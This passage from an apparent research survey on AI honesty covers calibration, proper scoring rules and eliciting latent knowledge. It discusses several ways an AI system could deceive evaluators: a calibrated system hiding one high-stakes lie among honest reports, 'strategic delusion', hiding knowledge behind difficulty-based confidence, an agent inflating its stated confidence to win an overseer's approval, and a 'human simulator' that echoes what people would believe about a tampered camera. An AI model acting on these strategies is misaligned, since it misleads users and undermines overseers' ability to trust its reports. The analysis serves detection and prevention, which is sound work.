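A forecaster can also be worse calibrated than another but far more useful. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains on odd days and stays dry on even ones. Someone who forecasts a 75% chance of rain on odd days and 25% on even days is miscalibrated, but separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly and has a Brier score of 0.0625. Someone who says 50% every day is calibrated but has a worse score of 0.25. Foster and Hart argue that expertise lies in the sorting. They also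 cite a theorem of Foster and Vohra that a randomised procedure can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather. The procedure requires no knowledge of weather, so good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster has any knowledge to conceal.

The Brier score alone can't detect the dishonesty that calibration misses. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out that a calibrated predictor might give a coin a 50% chance of heads because it knows the coin is fair, or because it can't distinguish two coins with opposite biases. Both reports are honest. A third predictor would be dishonest if it could distinguish the two coins and had credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in heads, but still reported 50% for each. All three predictors score 0.25, so identifying the dishonest one requires knowing that it could have scored 0.09 on average by reporting its credences.

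A system can also conceal part of what it knows and still be well calibrated. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated confidence estimates for 100,000 questions with ten answers each. An estimator that always gave 0.5 had a calibration error of 0.00. Another, which used the difficulty of each question but ignored the answer, had a calibration error of only 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.17. A system that knew which of its answers were wrong could hide that knowledge by basing its reported confidence only on how hard each question was.

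Real models can show a similar pattern without any sign of concealment. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B with a reward that included a Brier penalty. Its calibration error fell, but its stated confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had mostly shifted its reports among a few high values. This doesn't establish whether the model had information that its reports left out or never had it.

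### One lie among many good reports

*Truthful AI* gives a nastier example. A system assigns 90% to nine clearly true statements and to one clearly false one. Nine in ten are true, so the system is calibrated. Listeners who adopt its figure become slightly too doubtful about nine statements and badly wrong about the tenth. The average Brier score is

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\,(9\times0.01+0.81)=0.09,$$

which is also what an honest forecaster would expect on ten statements that she really considered 90% likely.

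The lie can be much rarer than that. Suppose a system has reported "90%" for a thousand statements, and 900 of them were true. It then reports 90% for one more statement that it knows is false. The share of true statements drops from 0.9 to 0.8991, which is too small a change for a calibration test to detect, and the system or its developer can choose the statement where a lie benefits them most. *Truthful AI* compares this to a person who is scrupulously truthful to win trust and then tells a single high-stakes lie.

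The paper's remedy is to judge statements individually. It defines a *negligent falsehood* as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, made when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators first estimate how likely the statement was to be false, using all the evidence, including any that emerged later. They then ask whether an AI system could have recognised this at the time, given the information it had, could easily have obtained, or should have received from its developer. They judge this by the abilities of contemporary AI systems in general, because a company could otherwise escape blame by deploying a system that seemed weak. In one example, an AI system that sells hats claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it. The claim is negligent if almost all other systems in the same business would have said something much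 more truthful, or admitted that they didn't know.

This standard catches a report of 90% on a clearly false statement, even if the system's other reports are good. It works less well against the forecaster who always says 50%, because only clearly false probability estimates count as negligent and a system can always decline to answer. It also never compares r with c. A sincere system can therefore commit a negligent falsehood because it is worse informed than its rivals. A second problem is that a system that knows more than its evaluators can lie to them undetected. *Truthful AI* accepts this second problem. In 2021 it judged that groups of human experts could still outperform AI on almost all questions, but it expected this to change.

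Certifying honesty is difficult because a system's beliefs are hard to read, but the paper also objects to the equation r = c itself. A system can satisfy it by changing what it believes to match what it says, as well as the reverse. If training rewards a system both for stating a convenient falsehood and for stating only what it believes, the system may come to believe the falsehood. The paper calls this *strategic delusion*, and suggests that a developer could even induce such a belief on demand, when it would mislead users most. The deluded system would pass any honesty test. Certification might also work only for designs whose beliefs inspectors can identify, which could make it expensive enough to deter developers.

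Strategic delusion is a good reason to compare c with f as well, but not to stop comparing r with c. *Truthful AI* itself recommends honesty tests as one part of certification. If a system's reports always match its beliefs, its occasional falsehoods are unlikely to be the most harmful kind.

### Calibration within every group

Another remedy is statistical, and judges groups of statements rather than the whole record or single statements. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced *multicalibration* to prevent unfair predictions. Its example is a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If this probability matches the community's average, the lender is calibrated on the community as a whole, but the prediction puts creditworthy members at a disadvantage. The constant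 forecaster does the same thing with towns.

Multicalibration starts from a collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires calibration inside each. For every group S in the collection and every reported value v,

$$\bigl|\,v-\text{frequency among cases in } S \text{ with report } v\,\bigr|\le\alpha,$$

where α is a small tolerance. Let S be the towns for which the assistant's credence is 0.9. It reports 0.5 there, rain falls in 90% of them, and the gap of 0.4 reveals the problem.

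A forecaster must have been able to identify the groups in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe rain forecasts made a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain for each day in the first city and 20% for each day in the second, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days were as sunny as the other city's but still got a forecast of 80%. But nobody could have picked out those days beforehand. The same restriction suits a definition of honesty, which should hold a system only to what it knew when it answered.

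Calibration on every possible subgroup would require essentially perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample, so the guarantees cover only groups above a minimum share γ of all cases. One of these guarantees needs a number of examples proportional to 1/γ^{3/2}, so allowing groups a tenth as large requires about 32 times as many examples. A single strategic lie among a thousand and one reports would therefore remain very hard to find by checking calibration on subgroups.

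With unlimited data, one could take the idea to its limit. Let x stand for everything the system has to go on in a given case, and treat each distinct x as a group of its own. If the report depends only on x, there is just one report per group, and calibration forces it to equal the frequency of truth in that group. So

$$r(x)=P(\text{true}\mid x)=q(x),$$

the best probability given the system's information. This demand is stronger than ordinary calibration because, as *Refinement as a Service* (2026) notes, ordinary calibration can hold when different signals share one number.

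Even at this limit, calibration requires the report r to equal q, whereas honesty requires r to equal the system's credence c. The two requirements agree only if the system's credence is already the best one. If q is 0.7, a system passes the test by reporting 0.7 and fails by reporting its actual credence of 0.9. A system can also fail out of ignorance, without concealing anything. Suppose the two biased coins carry serial numbers, and a predictor sees the numbers but has never learned what they mean. Its credence is 0.5 for both coins, so it honestly reports 50%, and that report fails the test within each serial number.

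Grouping cases by the system's credence would avoid the coin problem. The ignorant predictor would then pass, and the constant forecaster would still fail. But anyone who could group cases this way could compare r with c directly and wouldn't need calibration. In practice, an observer has to guess the groups from outside the system. For example, if an assistant reports a 50% chance of rain for every town but keeps moving its user's picnics away from the wet ones, it can evidently tell the wet towns from the dry ones.

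### Correcting a model's confidence from outside

Developers can also adjust a model's confidence figures after training. *Platt scaling*, one of the methods that Xia and colleagues tested, learns a scale and a shift from past answers and uses them to correct later figures. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of its answers to some kind of question, reports 0.9, and is right 70% of the time. A developer adds a program that changes each 0.9 to 0.7 before the user sees it. The expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21, but the model may not have become more honest, because the figure the user sees no longer matches the model's credence.

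If the model is the speaker, the answer is no. Before, it was overconfident but sincere, because r equaled c. Now r is 0.7 and c is still 0.9, so the user receives a more accurate number that no longer matches the model's own confidence. This case is the fourth row of the table.

The other answer treats the model and the correcting program together as the speaker. The combined system has access to a record of past answers, and 0.7 is the right figure given that record, so the system is reporting what it knows. People who know that they are overconfident and lower their estimates accordingly don't seem dishonest either. But the analogy is imperfect, because a coherent person who lowers her estimate has also changed her belief, while the program changes only the figure the user sees. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster with coherent probabilities expects to be well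 calibrated, so if she expects only 70% of such answers to be right, she no longer has a credence of 0.9 in them.

Both answers assume that 0.9 was a credence. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) gives a reason to doubt such assumptions. Suppose a rule changes every 80% to 70%, and exactly one of five equally likely outcomes will happen. Each outcome has a probability of 20%, and the corrected figures must be equal and add up to 100%, so each stays at 20%. The chance that one of the first four happens therefore stays at 80%, which contradicts the rule. In general, if a correction depends only on the number, and the figures obey the laws of probability before and after it, the correction can't change anything. Where such a correction does work, the original figures were just responses on a scale that looked like probability.

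This doesn't settle the model's case, because its developer corrects only the model's probability that its answer is right. Changing 0.9 to 0.7 for "right" and 0.1 to 0.3 for "wrong" is coherent. Kadane and Fischhoff accept the same kind of correction for a forecaster who predicts rain too often. They also warn that the probabilities people give depend on how they are asked, and tend to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, so a correction learned on one set of questions can make calibration worse on another.

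A third possibility is that the model's credence was 0.7 all along and it exaggerated. Then the program happens to restore r = c, but the model is no more honest than before. Recalibration can undo any lie that is consistent enough. Suppose the rain assistant reported 10% whenever its credence was 0.9, and 90% whenever it was 0.1. Its Brier score would be 0.73, and relabelling the two figures would bring it down to 0.09. The assistant that always says 50% would stay at 0.25, because relabelling can't separate cases that received the same report.

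If a model reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, an outside observer can't tell whether it is sincerely overconfident or exaggerating. A developer who doesn't know which can still describe the corrected figure accurately by telling users that answers like this one have been right 70% of the time. The record of right and wrong answers can't support the, statement "the model is 70% sure", because that is a claim about c, the model's actual confidence.

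## Scoring rules and calibration measures that reward or punish honest reports

A record of forecasts and outcomes cannot show what a forecaster's credences were, but an evaluator may be able to elicit them with a reward that she expects to be highest when she reports honestly. Statisticians have long known how to design such rewards for reports of probabilities. Designing them for plain answers is harder. Under the usual measures of calibration, a forecaster can often improve her result by misreporting.

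### Strictly proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty to each combination of reported probability and outcome. It is *strictly proper* if a forecaster always expects a lower penalty from reporting her own credence than from any other report.

The Brier score has this property, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster has credence c in rain and reports r. She expects the penalty (r − 1)² with probability c and r² with probability 1 − c, which gives

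$$c(r-1)^2+(1-c)r^2=r^2-2cr+c=(r-c)^2+c(1-c).$$

Her report doesn't affect the term c(1 − c). The other term is zero when r = c and positive otherwise, so honesty is the unique best choice.

The *logarithmic score* is −ln r if it rains and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. The expected penalty, −c ln r − (1 − c) ln(1 − r), changes with r at the rate (r − c)/(r(1 − r)). The expected penalty therefore falls until r reaches c and then rises, so this score is strictly proper too. Unlike the Brier score, it gives an infinite penalty to someone who reports certainty and is wrong.

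The absolute error, the plain distance that came up in Krauss's case, is not strictly proper. The expected penalty is c + (1 − 2c)r, a straight line in r, which slopes downwards whenever c is above 0.5, so anyone who thinks rain more likely than not does best to report 100%. These are the expected penalties for a forecaster with a credence of 0.7:

| Report r | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error |
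|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

### What a misreport costs

If we change the sign, so that penalties become rewards, all strictly proper scoring rules turn out to have the same structure. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, credit Savage (1971) with the framework and Gneiting and Raftery (2007) with the comprehensive treatment. Take any strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that bends upwards throughout. The corresponding rule gives a forecaster with credence c and report r an expected reward of

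$$G(r)+G'(r)(c-r).$$

For a fixed r, this is the tangent to the curve at r. The forecaster's report determines the tangent, and her expected reward is the tangent's height at her credence c. The tangents of a convex curve lie below it except where they touch it, so she does best by reporting c. Conversely, every strictly proper rule comes from such a curve, apart from technicalities at the endpoints.

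The gap between the curve and the tangent is the reward she expects to lose by misreporting:

$$G(c)-G(r)-G'(r)(c-r).$$

For the Brier score, G(p) = p² − p and the gap is (r − c)². For the logarithmic score, the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the online proposal about deception used to compare a speaker's credence with a hearer's. Each strictly proper rule thus has its own measure of how far a report is from the credence, and two reports that are equally far on one measure may not be on another. If c is 0.7, reports of 0.95 and 0.45 both have a gap of 0.0625 on the Brier score, but their gaps on the logarithmic score are 0.32 and 0.13.

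Scoring rules also differ in how they weight different users' losses. Suppose a user loses t by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 1 − t by getting wet without one. She should carry it when the chance of rain is above the threshold t. If users with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 all act on the same report r, their average loss is r²/2 on a dry day and (1 − r)²/2 on a wet one, which is half the Brier score. Lovén and colleagues use a general version of this representation, due to Schervish, in which the Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so it suits users for whom the difference between 98% and 99.9% matters.

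These incentives are weak for small lies. Under the Brier score, a forecaster whose report differs from her credence by 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to her expected penalty. If her credence is 0.7, an honest report scores either 0.09 or 0.49 on a single day, so she would need a lot of forecasts to notice the difference.

### Rewarding a plain answer

An assistant often has to give an answer without a probability. Suppose a user asks which of three towns will get the most rain, and the assistant's credences are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. If it earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, its expected score for naming a town equals its credence in that town, so it should name the first. Rewarding correct answers therefore elicits the most probable of finitely many options, which statisticians call the *mode*. The answer doesn't show how probable that option is, and in this example the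 assistant's credence that its answer is wrong is 0.6.

*When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (Gneiting, 2017) shows that essentially no other system of penalties has this effect. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to be cautious, and so penalizes saying "dry" before a wet day three times as heavily as saying "rain" before a dry one. An assistant with a credence of 0.3 in rain then expects a penalty of 0.9 for "dry" and 0.7 for "rain", so it does best to say "rain". That statement is insincere on Marsili's comparative condition, because the assistant thinks it more likely false than true. The developer has therefore rewarded the assistant for misstating its view.

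If a quantity such as millimetres of rain can be any real number, the assistant's credences form a density curve, and the mode is the location of its peak. Giving a point for an exact answer doesn't reward reporting the mode, because every exact value has zero probability. Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that no other scoring rule does so either, if the assistant's distribution may be any distribution with a density. The result doesn't apply to a finite list of options, where giving one point for a correct answer rewards reporting the mode.

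Heinrich's theorem also leaves open whether a rule might work for better-behaved distributions. His proof relies on densities with a tall peak that contains almost no probability, which are rare in practice. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) extended the result to continuous densities with a single local maximum. To see why, consider a flat density for rainfall between 0 and 10 mm. Single-peaked densities with their peak at 3 mm can come arbitrarily close to it, and so can others with their peak at 7 mm. A rule that elicits the mode must give the answer 3 a lower average penalty than 7 when the peak is at 3, and the reverse when it is at 7. As both kinds of density approach the flat one, the two answers must therefore get the same average penalty over the interval. Applying this argument to every interval shows that the penalty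 hardly depends on the answer, so the rule cannot elicit the mode.

Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) showed in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that an evaluator also cannot get the mode indirectly, by computing it from a small number of other quantities that she elicits, at least if those quantities meet a standard technical condition called identifiability.

Other summaries of a distribution are easier to elicit. Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median. Absolute error failed for probabilities because, if we code rain as 1 and no rain as 0, the median is 1 whenever rain is more likely than not. When a density is symmetric as well as continuous and single-peaked, its mean, median and mode are equal, so a rule that elicits the mean also gives the mode.

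Graders of numerical answers usually accept near misses. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) shows that the best answer under a fixed tolerance is the midpoint of the most probable interval of the permitted width. It discusses a proposal from survival analysis that would count a predicted lifetime of two months as reasonably accurate if the patient died after one to four months. Changing the tolerance can change the best answer. Suppose an assistant gives a 10% chance to rainfall within a band 0.1 mm wide around 2 mm, and spreads the other 90% evenly between 8 and 12 mm. With a tolerance of 0.05 mm, the answer "2" succeeds with probability 0.1 and "10" with probability 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.5 mm, "2" still has a probability of 0.1, but "10" now has 0.23. An assistant that changes its answer when the tolerance changes has the same beliefs as before and is not lying, because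 the new tolerance makes it a different question.

### Why calibration errors reward vagueness

An evaluator who wants honest probabilities might think of scoring forecasters on their calibration. But miscalibration is only the first part of the three-part split of the Brier score described earlier. With the other two parts combined, and f again standing for the frequency of rain among days with the same report, the split is

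$$\overline{(r-y)^2}=\overline{(r-f)^2}+\overline{f(1-f)}.$$

The second term is low when the reports are informative, meaning that they separate wet days from dry ones. The assistant that reported 80% on five days and 60% on the other five had a Brier score of 0.24, of which 0.04 was miscalibration and 0.20 was the second term. Reporting 70% on all ten days would have removed the miscalibration but raised the second term to 0.21.

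If the evaluator scores only calibration, a forecaster can gain by being vague. A calibration measure is *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimises her expected error by reporting them. (The same condition covers a forecaster with mistaken credences, who calculates her expected error from those.) Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, give a simple example of a measure that is not truthful. There are n independent events with probabilities 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and the evaluator calculates the expected calibration error separately for each distinct report. An honest forecaster never reports the same number twice, so every group contains one event and its frequency is 0 or 1. An event with probability p contributes an expected gap of

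$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p),$$

and the average over all the events is close to 1/3. If she reports 0.5 every time, there is one group, and about half its events occur. With 100 events the expected error is about 0.03, and with 10,000 it is about 0.003. The honest forecaster's error stays near 1/3 however many events there are.

The measure counts the randomness of single outcomes as miscalibration, even when an honest forecaster reports the true probabilities. It can even give a better score to a forecaster who really is miscalibrated. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the probabilities are drawn at random between 1/3 and 2/3. Honest reports then have a measured error of at least 1/3 in every sample. Someone who always said 60% would be off by 0.1 on average and still get a better score.

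Sorting reports into wider groups reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 events and ten groups, the honest forecaster in Lu and colleagues' example expects an error of about 0.03, while the forecaster who always says 50% expects about 0.01. In general, the honest forecaster's expected error with m groups is roughly √m times what it would be with one group.

Hartline and colleagues also prove more generally that, under every calibration measure known before theirs, a forecaster who replaces each report with the average of her reports never does worse, whatever the outcomes. For the expected calibration error, this is because averaging puts all the reports in a single group, where overestimates and underestimates cancel. Hartline and colleagues point out that a doctor whose hospital assessed her tumour forecasts this way would have an incentive to report something other than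 her real assessment.

### Lying to balance the record

When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can also choose later reports to make up for earlier bad luck. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), which began the systematic study of the subject, describes a sequence of three-event blocks. In weather terms, each block has a day with a 50% chance of rain, then a day certain to be dry, then a day certain to be wet. An honest forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 blocks, the number of wet days among her 50% forecasts will typically be about four away from 50, and most calibration measures penalise her for this.

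A strategic forecaster can avoid the penalty. She reports 50% on the first day of each block. If it rains, she reports 50% again on the second day, which she knows will be dry. If it doesn't rain, she waits and reports 50% on the third day, which she knows will be wet. It then rains on exactly half of the days she gives 50%, and her other forecasts are all correct. She is perfectly calibrated even though she lies once in every block about an outcome she knows for certain.

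Haghtalab and colleagues compared existing measures by how much an honest forecaster could lose to a strategic one over T events, counting total rather than average error:

| Measure | Strategic forecaster's error | Honest forecaster's error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | zero | proportional to T |
| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration | zero | proportional to √T |
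| U-calibration error | bounded | proportional to √T |

These errors come from the worst cases found, but the problem is not limited to unusual examples. Under the smooth calibration error, which reduces the effect of tiny differences between reports, honest reporting does worse than some other strategy on every sequence of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The honest error grows at least as fast as √T, while the other strategy's error grows no faster than a power of log T.

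### Truthful calibration measures

Proper scoring rules are truthful, but they don't measure calibration. A good calibration measure should be *complete*, meaning that the average error of correct forecasts goes to zero as the sample grows. The Brier score isn't complete, because someone who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25 on every flip.

Haghtalab and colleagues looked for a measure with both properties. Their *subsampled smooth calibration error* selects each event with probability one half, computes the smooth calibration error on the selected events, and averages over all possible selections. A forecaster who wants to offset an earlier error doesn't know whether the evaluator will count that error, so offsetting no longer helps much. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any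 forecaster could achieve, so lying can still reduce the expected error, but only by a constant factor.

The U-calibration error measures the largest loss that any user could suffer by trusting the forecasts instead of the best constant forecast, so a low error limits how much users can regret acting on them. However, *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that this measure rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. The paper also proves that any measure that always bounds users' regret must sometimes reward strategic forecasts over honest ones, if it gives 50% forecasts of T fair coin tosses a total error of order √T at most. In some situations, such a measure gives an honest forecaster an error proportional to T, while a strategic forecaster can keep the error to order √T.

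This impossibility depends on users who change their action abruptly at an exact probability. If random noise blurs the probabilities slightly, the conflict mostly disappears. Qiao and Zhao's measure adds up the forecasting errors on all reports below a cut-off, takes the worst cut-off, and averages over random selections of events. It bounds users' regret and is truthful up to a factor that grows very slowly as the noise shrinks. For independent events, the factor is constant even without noise.

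Hartline and colleagues found a perfectly truthful measure for the simpler case in which the forecaster makes all her reports before seeing any outcomes. It works as follows:

1. Draw a boundary q at random between 0 and 1, and divide the reports into those below q and the rest.
2. In each of the two groups, add up the differences r − y and square the total.
3. Add the two squares, divide by T², and average over all values of q.

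To see why it is truthful, take one group and suppose the outcomes are independent with probabilities p. The expected square of the total is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum (r-y)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]=\Bigl(\sum (r-p)\Bigr)^2+\sum p(1-p).$$

Honest reports make the first term zero. The second term comes from chance, and its total over both groups doesn't depend on how the reports divide the events, because each event belongs to exactly one group. The usual squared calibration error divides each group's square by its size, so the chance term grows with the number of groups. A forecaster can then reduce the chance term by giving many events the same report, and the new measure removes that advantage.

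It does little to punish vagueness, though. In the example with probabilities 1/n, 2/n, ..., someone who always reports their exact average has the same expected error as an honest forecaster. Honesty is the only optimum if the forecaster must choose her method before the events are drawn at random. Even then, if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an honest forecaster has an expected error of 1/(6T) and one who always says 50% has an expected error of 1/(4T), and both go to zero as T grows. Their expected Brier scores would be 0.17 and 0.25 for any T. Every complete calibration measure has this weakness in large samples, because always saying 50% is perfectly calibrated here. Truthful calibration measures stop punishing honest forecasters, but an evaluator who wants to reward them for sharing what they know still needs a proper score.

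Lu and colleagues extended the method to questions with more than two possible answers. If the evaluator squares the total error in each group and doesn't divide by group size, the measure is truthful for the whole list of probabilities, however she draws the groups, as long as she doesn't use the outcomes to draw them. But language models more often give one answer with a confidence, and the method fails in that case. Suppose a question has 20 options, one with a probability of 0.5 and another with 0.1. If the model names the likelier option with 50% confidence, the chance term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per question. If it names the other with 10% confidence, the term is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the model gets a better result by deliberately choosing a less likely answer.

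Their correction adds a small penalty for wrong answers, equal to the share of wrong answers divided by the number of questions. For an answer with true probability p and honest confidence, the expected contribution becomes

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)=1-p^2,$$

which is 0.75 for the likelier option and 0.99 for the other. The model now does best to give its most probable answer and its real confidence in it. Lu and colleagues also tested their measures on image classifiers. When they changed the number of groups from 5 to 2,000, the usual confidence error reversed its ranking of better and worse classifiers, while the truthful measures kept roughly the same order.

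### When the forecaster cares about something else

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator eventually learns the outcome and that the forecaster wants only to minimise the expected penalty, but either assumption can fail.

For many questions people ask an AI system, the evaluator can score the answer only against somebody's judgement. Suppose a grader recognises every true statement but also accepts a fifth of the false ones. A system with a credence of 0.7 in a statement should expect the grader to accept it with probability 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.76. If a Brier penalty is based on the grader's verdict, the system minimises its expected penalty by reporting this 0.76 rather than the 0.7 it assigns to the statement itself. Economists have designed mechanisms that reward honest reports by comparing them with other people's reports instead of outcomes, but these replace one set of assumptions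 with another.

Forecasters may also care about more than the average penalty. A risk-averse forecaster with a credence of 60% might report 50%, because that guarantees a Brier penalty of 0.25, while an honest report gives either 0.16 or 0.36. A competition that rewards only the winner encourages extreme reports, because a forecaster has to beat everyone else. Lovén and colleagues mention work on such competitions and on cases where a forecast determines what somebody does. When a forecast has that effect, a forecaster may misreport to bring about the decision she prefers.

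The simplest case is a reward for sounding confident. Suppose an assistant receives the negative Brier score plus 0.2r, because users approve of confident answers. Leaving out the constant term, its expected reward is

$$-(r-c)^2+0.2r.$$

The slope is −2(r − c) + 0.2, which is zero at r = c + 0.1. A system with a credence of 0.7 does best by reporting 0.8, which lowers its expected accuracy by 0.01 and raises its approval by 0.02. Doubling the weight on the Brier term would halve the exaggeration. With the logarithmic score, the best report would be about 0.74. This is because, for small bonuses, the shift is roughly the slope of the bonus divided by G″(c), the curvature of the function that generates the score.

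Any such bonus, however small, causes the shift. Let h(r) be a smooth bonus added for report r. For honesty to remain optimal at every credence c, the slope of the total reward must be zero at r = c. The scoring rule's slope is already zero there, so h′(c) must be zero for every c, and h must be constant. Lovén and colleagues prove this as a corollary of the older characterisation. Their abstract covers only bonuses that are not straight lines, but the example with 0.2r shows that a straight-line bonus can also cause the shift.

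A reader who knew about this bonus could recover any credence below 0.9 by subtracting 0.1 from the report, but higher credences all lead to a report of 100%. A bonus for passing a threshold does more damage. Suppose the assistant receives an extra 0.04 whenever it reports at least 90%. Raising its report from its credence c to 0.9 lowers its expected score by (0.9 − c)², which is less than 0.04 if c is between 0.7 and 0.9. All credences in that range therefore lead to a report of 90%, so a reader can't tell them apart. An assistant with a credence of 0.65 still reports it honestly.

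### The behavioural credibility trilemma

Threshold bonuses arise naturally when an AI agent has to state its confidence before acting. A coding agent, for example, might say how likely a change is to work, and its overseer lets it proceed only if the figure is high enough. Lovén and colleagues study an agent that knows its true chance of success, receives a proper score for its report, and gains something whenever the overseer approves. They define three goals:

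- *Helpfulness*: the agent always chooses the most valuable action.
- *Calibration*: for every action, its report equals the true chance of success.
- *Autonomy*: the overseer always approves.

Their theorem states that no agent can fully achieve all three goals if, on some tasks, the most valuable action has a chance of success below the approval threshold. On such a task, a helpful agent chooses that action, and a calibrated agent reports the action's chance of success, which is too low to guarantee approval. With a sharp threshold, any two of the goals are compatible. The agent can keep two by accepting refusals, exaggerating its confidence, or choosing safer and less valuable actions (if there are any).

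Put this way, the theorem nearly restates the purpose of a threshold, since an overseer who refuses risky actions will sometimes refuse an honest agent. It also depends on a strict definition of calibration. Under the ordinary definition, an agent could achieve all three goals by reporting its average chance of success on every task, as long as that average was above the threshold. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge this and reject the ordinary definition, because the overseer would learn nothing about the task at hand from such reports. Their strict calibration amounts to honesty because they assume that the agent knows the true chances.

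More surprisingly, they show that the overseer's best policy can be to set her approval threshold above the chance of success she requires. Suppose she wants to approve only actions with at least a 70% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent on every task. If she sets the threshold at 70%, agents with chances between 50% and 70% will exaggerate and be approved. If she sets it at 90%, exactly those with a chance of at least 70% will report 90% or more. Her decisions are then as good as if she could see the true chances, although many of the reports are false. This stops working once approval is worth more than (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, because some agents below 70% would then be willing to claim certainty. An overseer can therefore make good use of dishonest reports if she knows how much the agent gains from approval, but a user who takes "90%" literally is misled.

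Detecting the exaggeration from the agent's record takes time. Lovén and colleagues give a bound showing that about 600 observations are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.1 with error rates of 5%. A sincerely overconfident agent would also fail this test.

To test the theory, they had the language model Qwen-2.5-7B generate up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. A program then picked the answer with the highest payoff, which was a Brier term plus a bonus for confidence above a threshold. They measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, because the confidence it stated was almost always 100%. Without the bonus, picking the best of 32 answers halved the Brier score. With a large bonus, the score was 41% worse than when answers were selected without one. When the threshold was 0.7, 66%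 of the answers selected for questions the model usually got wrong had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. Two other models gave similar results. Selecting for such a payoff therefore favours inflated confidence, as the formula already implied. But the experiment didn't train any model or give it a reason to exaggerate, so it leaves open how much a model would learn to do so. Under a sharp threshold, a model that starts out honest and improves in small steps might never reach an exaggeration large enough to raise its payoff.

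Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which give up some autonomy. One is to bind the agent in advance to honest reports and have it pass tasks below the threshold to someone more competent, which requires a way of enforcing the commitment. The other is to have a separate critic report the chance of success. The critic receives only the Brier score and gains nothing from approval, so honest reporting again gives it the best expected score. This works only if the critic knows what the acting system knows about its chances. Otherwise, the critic's honest report will describe only the critic's own credence.

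## Honesty as giving one's best guess

A scoring rule can reward an honest report only if somebody eventually learns the outcome. But people also want to ask AI systems questions whose answers nobody can check. Researchers call the problem of training a system to answer these questions honestly *eliciting latent knowledge*. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose defining an honest answer as the system's best guess, and prove that a common kind of training can't guarantee honest answers.

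### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects the diamond inside by choosing between plans, many too complicated for people to follow. For each plan, it predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people judge whether the prediction looks good. A plan that tampers with the camera can look as good as one that stops a thief. But a system that correctly predicts the tampered picture must have taken the tampering into account, so in some sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone.

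The obvious approach is to train the system to answer questions about easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it answers hard ones honestly too. Christiano and colleagues describe two systems that would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* reports what it has worked out about the vault in human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. If a theft leaves no trace on camera, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is safe.

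### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues make this precise with *causal influence diagrams*. Each diagram has a node for each variable, an arrow for each causal influence, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. It also marks which variables are decisions and which measure success. In their main example, an AI weather reporter receives a question Q and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then chooses an answer D and earns a score U.

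Sunshine, Y, influences the measurements, so an arrow runs from Y to each of them. Arrows also run from the measurements and the question to the answer, and from all of these to the score. Neither the reporter nor its developers observe sunshine, so it is *latent* for both, and no arrow runs directly from it to the answer or the score. The reporter has to infer it, and the developers can't grade answers against it. A system may still know more than its developers about a variable that is latent for both, if it draws better inferences from the same data. For example, a drone may infer more from its laser measurements than an operator who receives all of them but can't interpret them.

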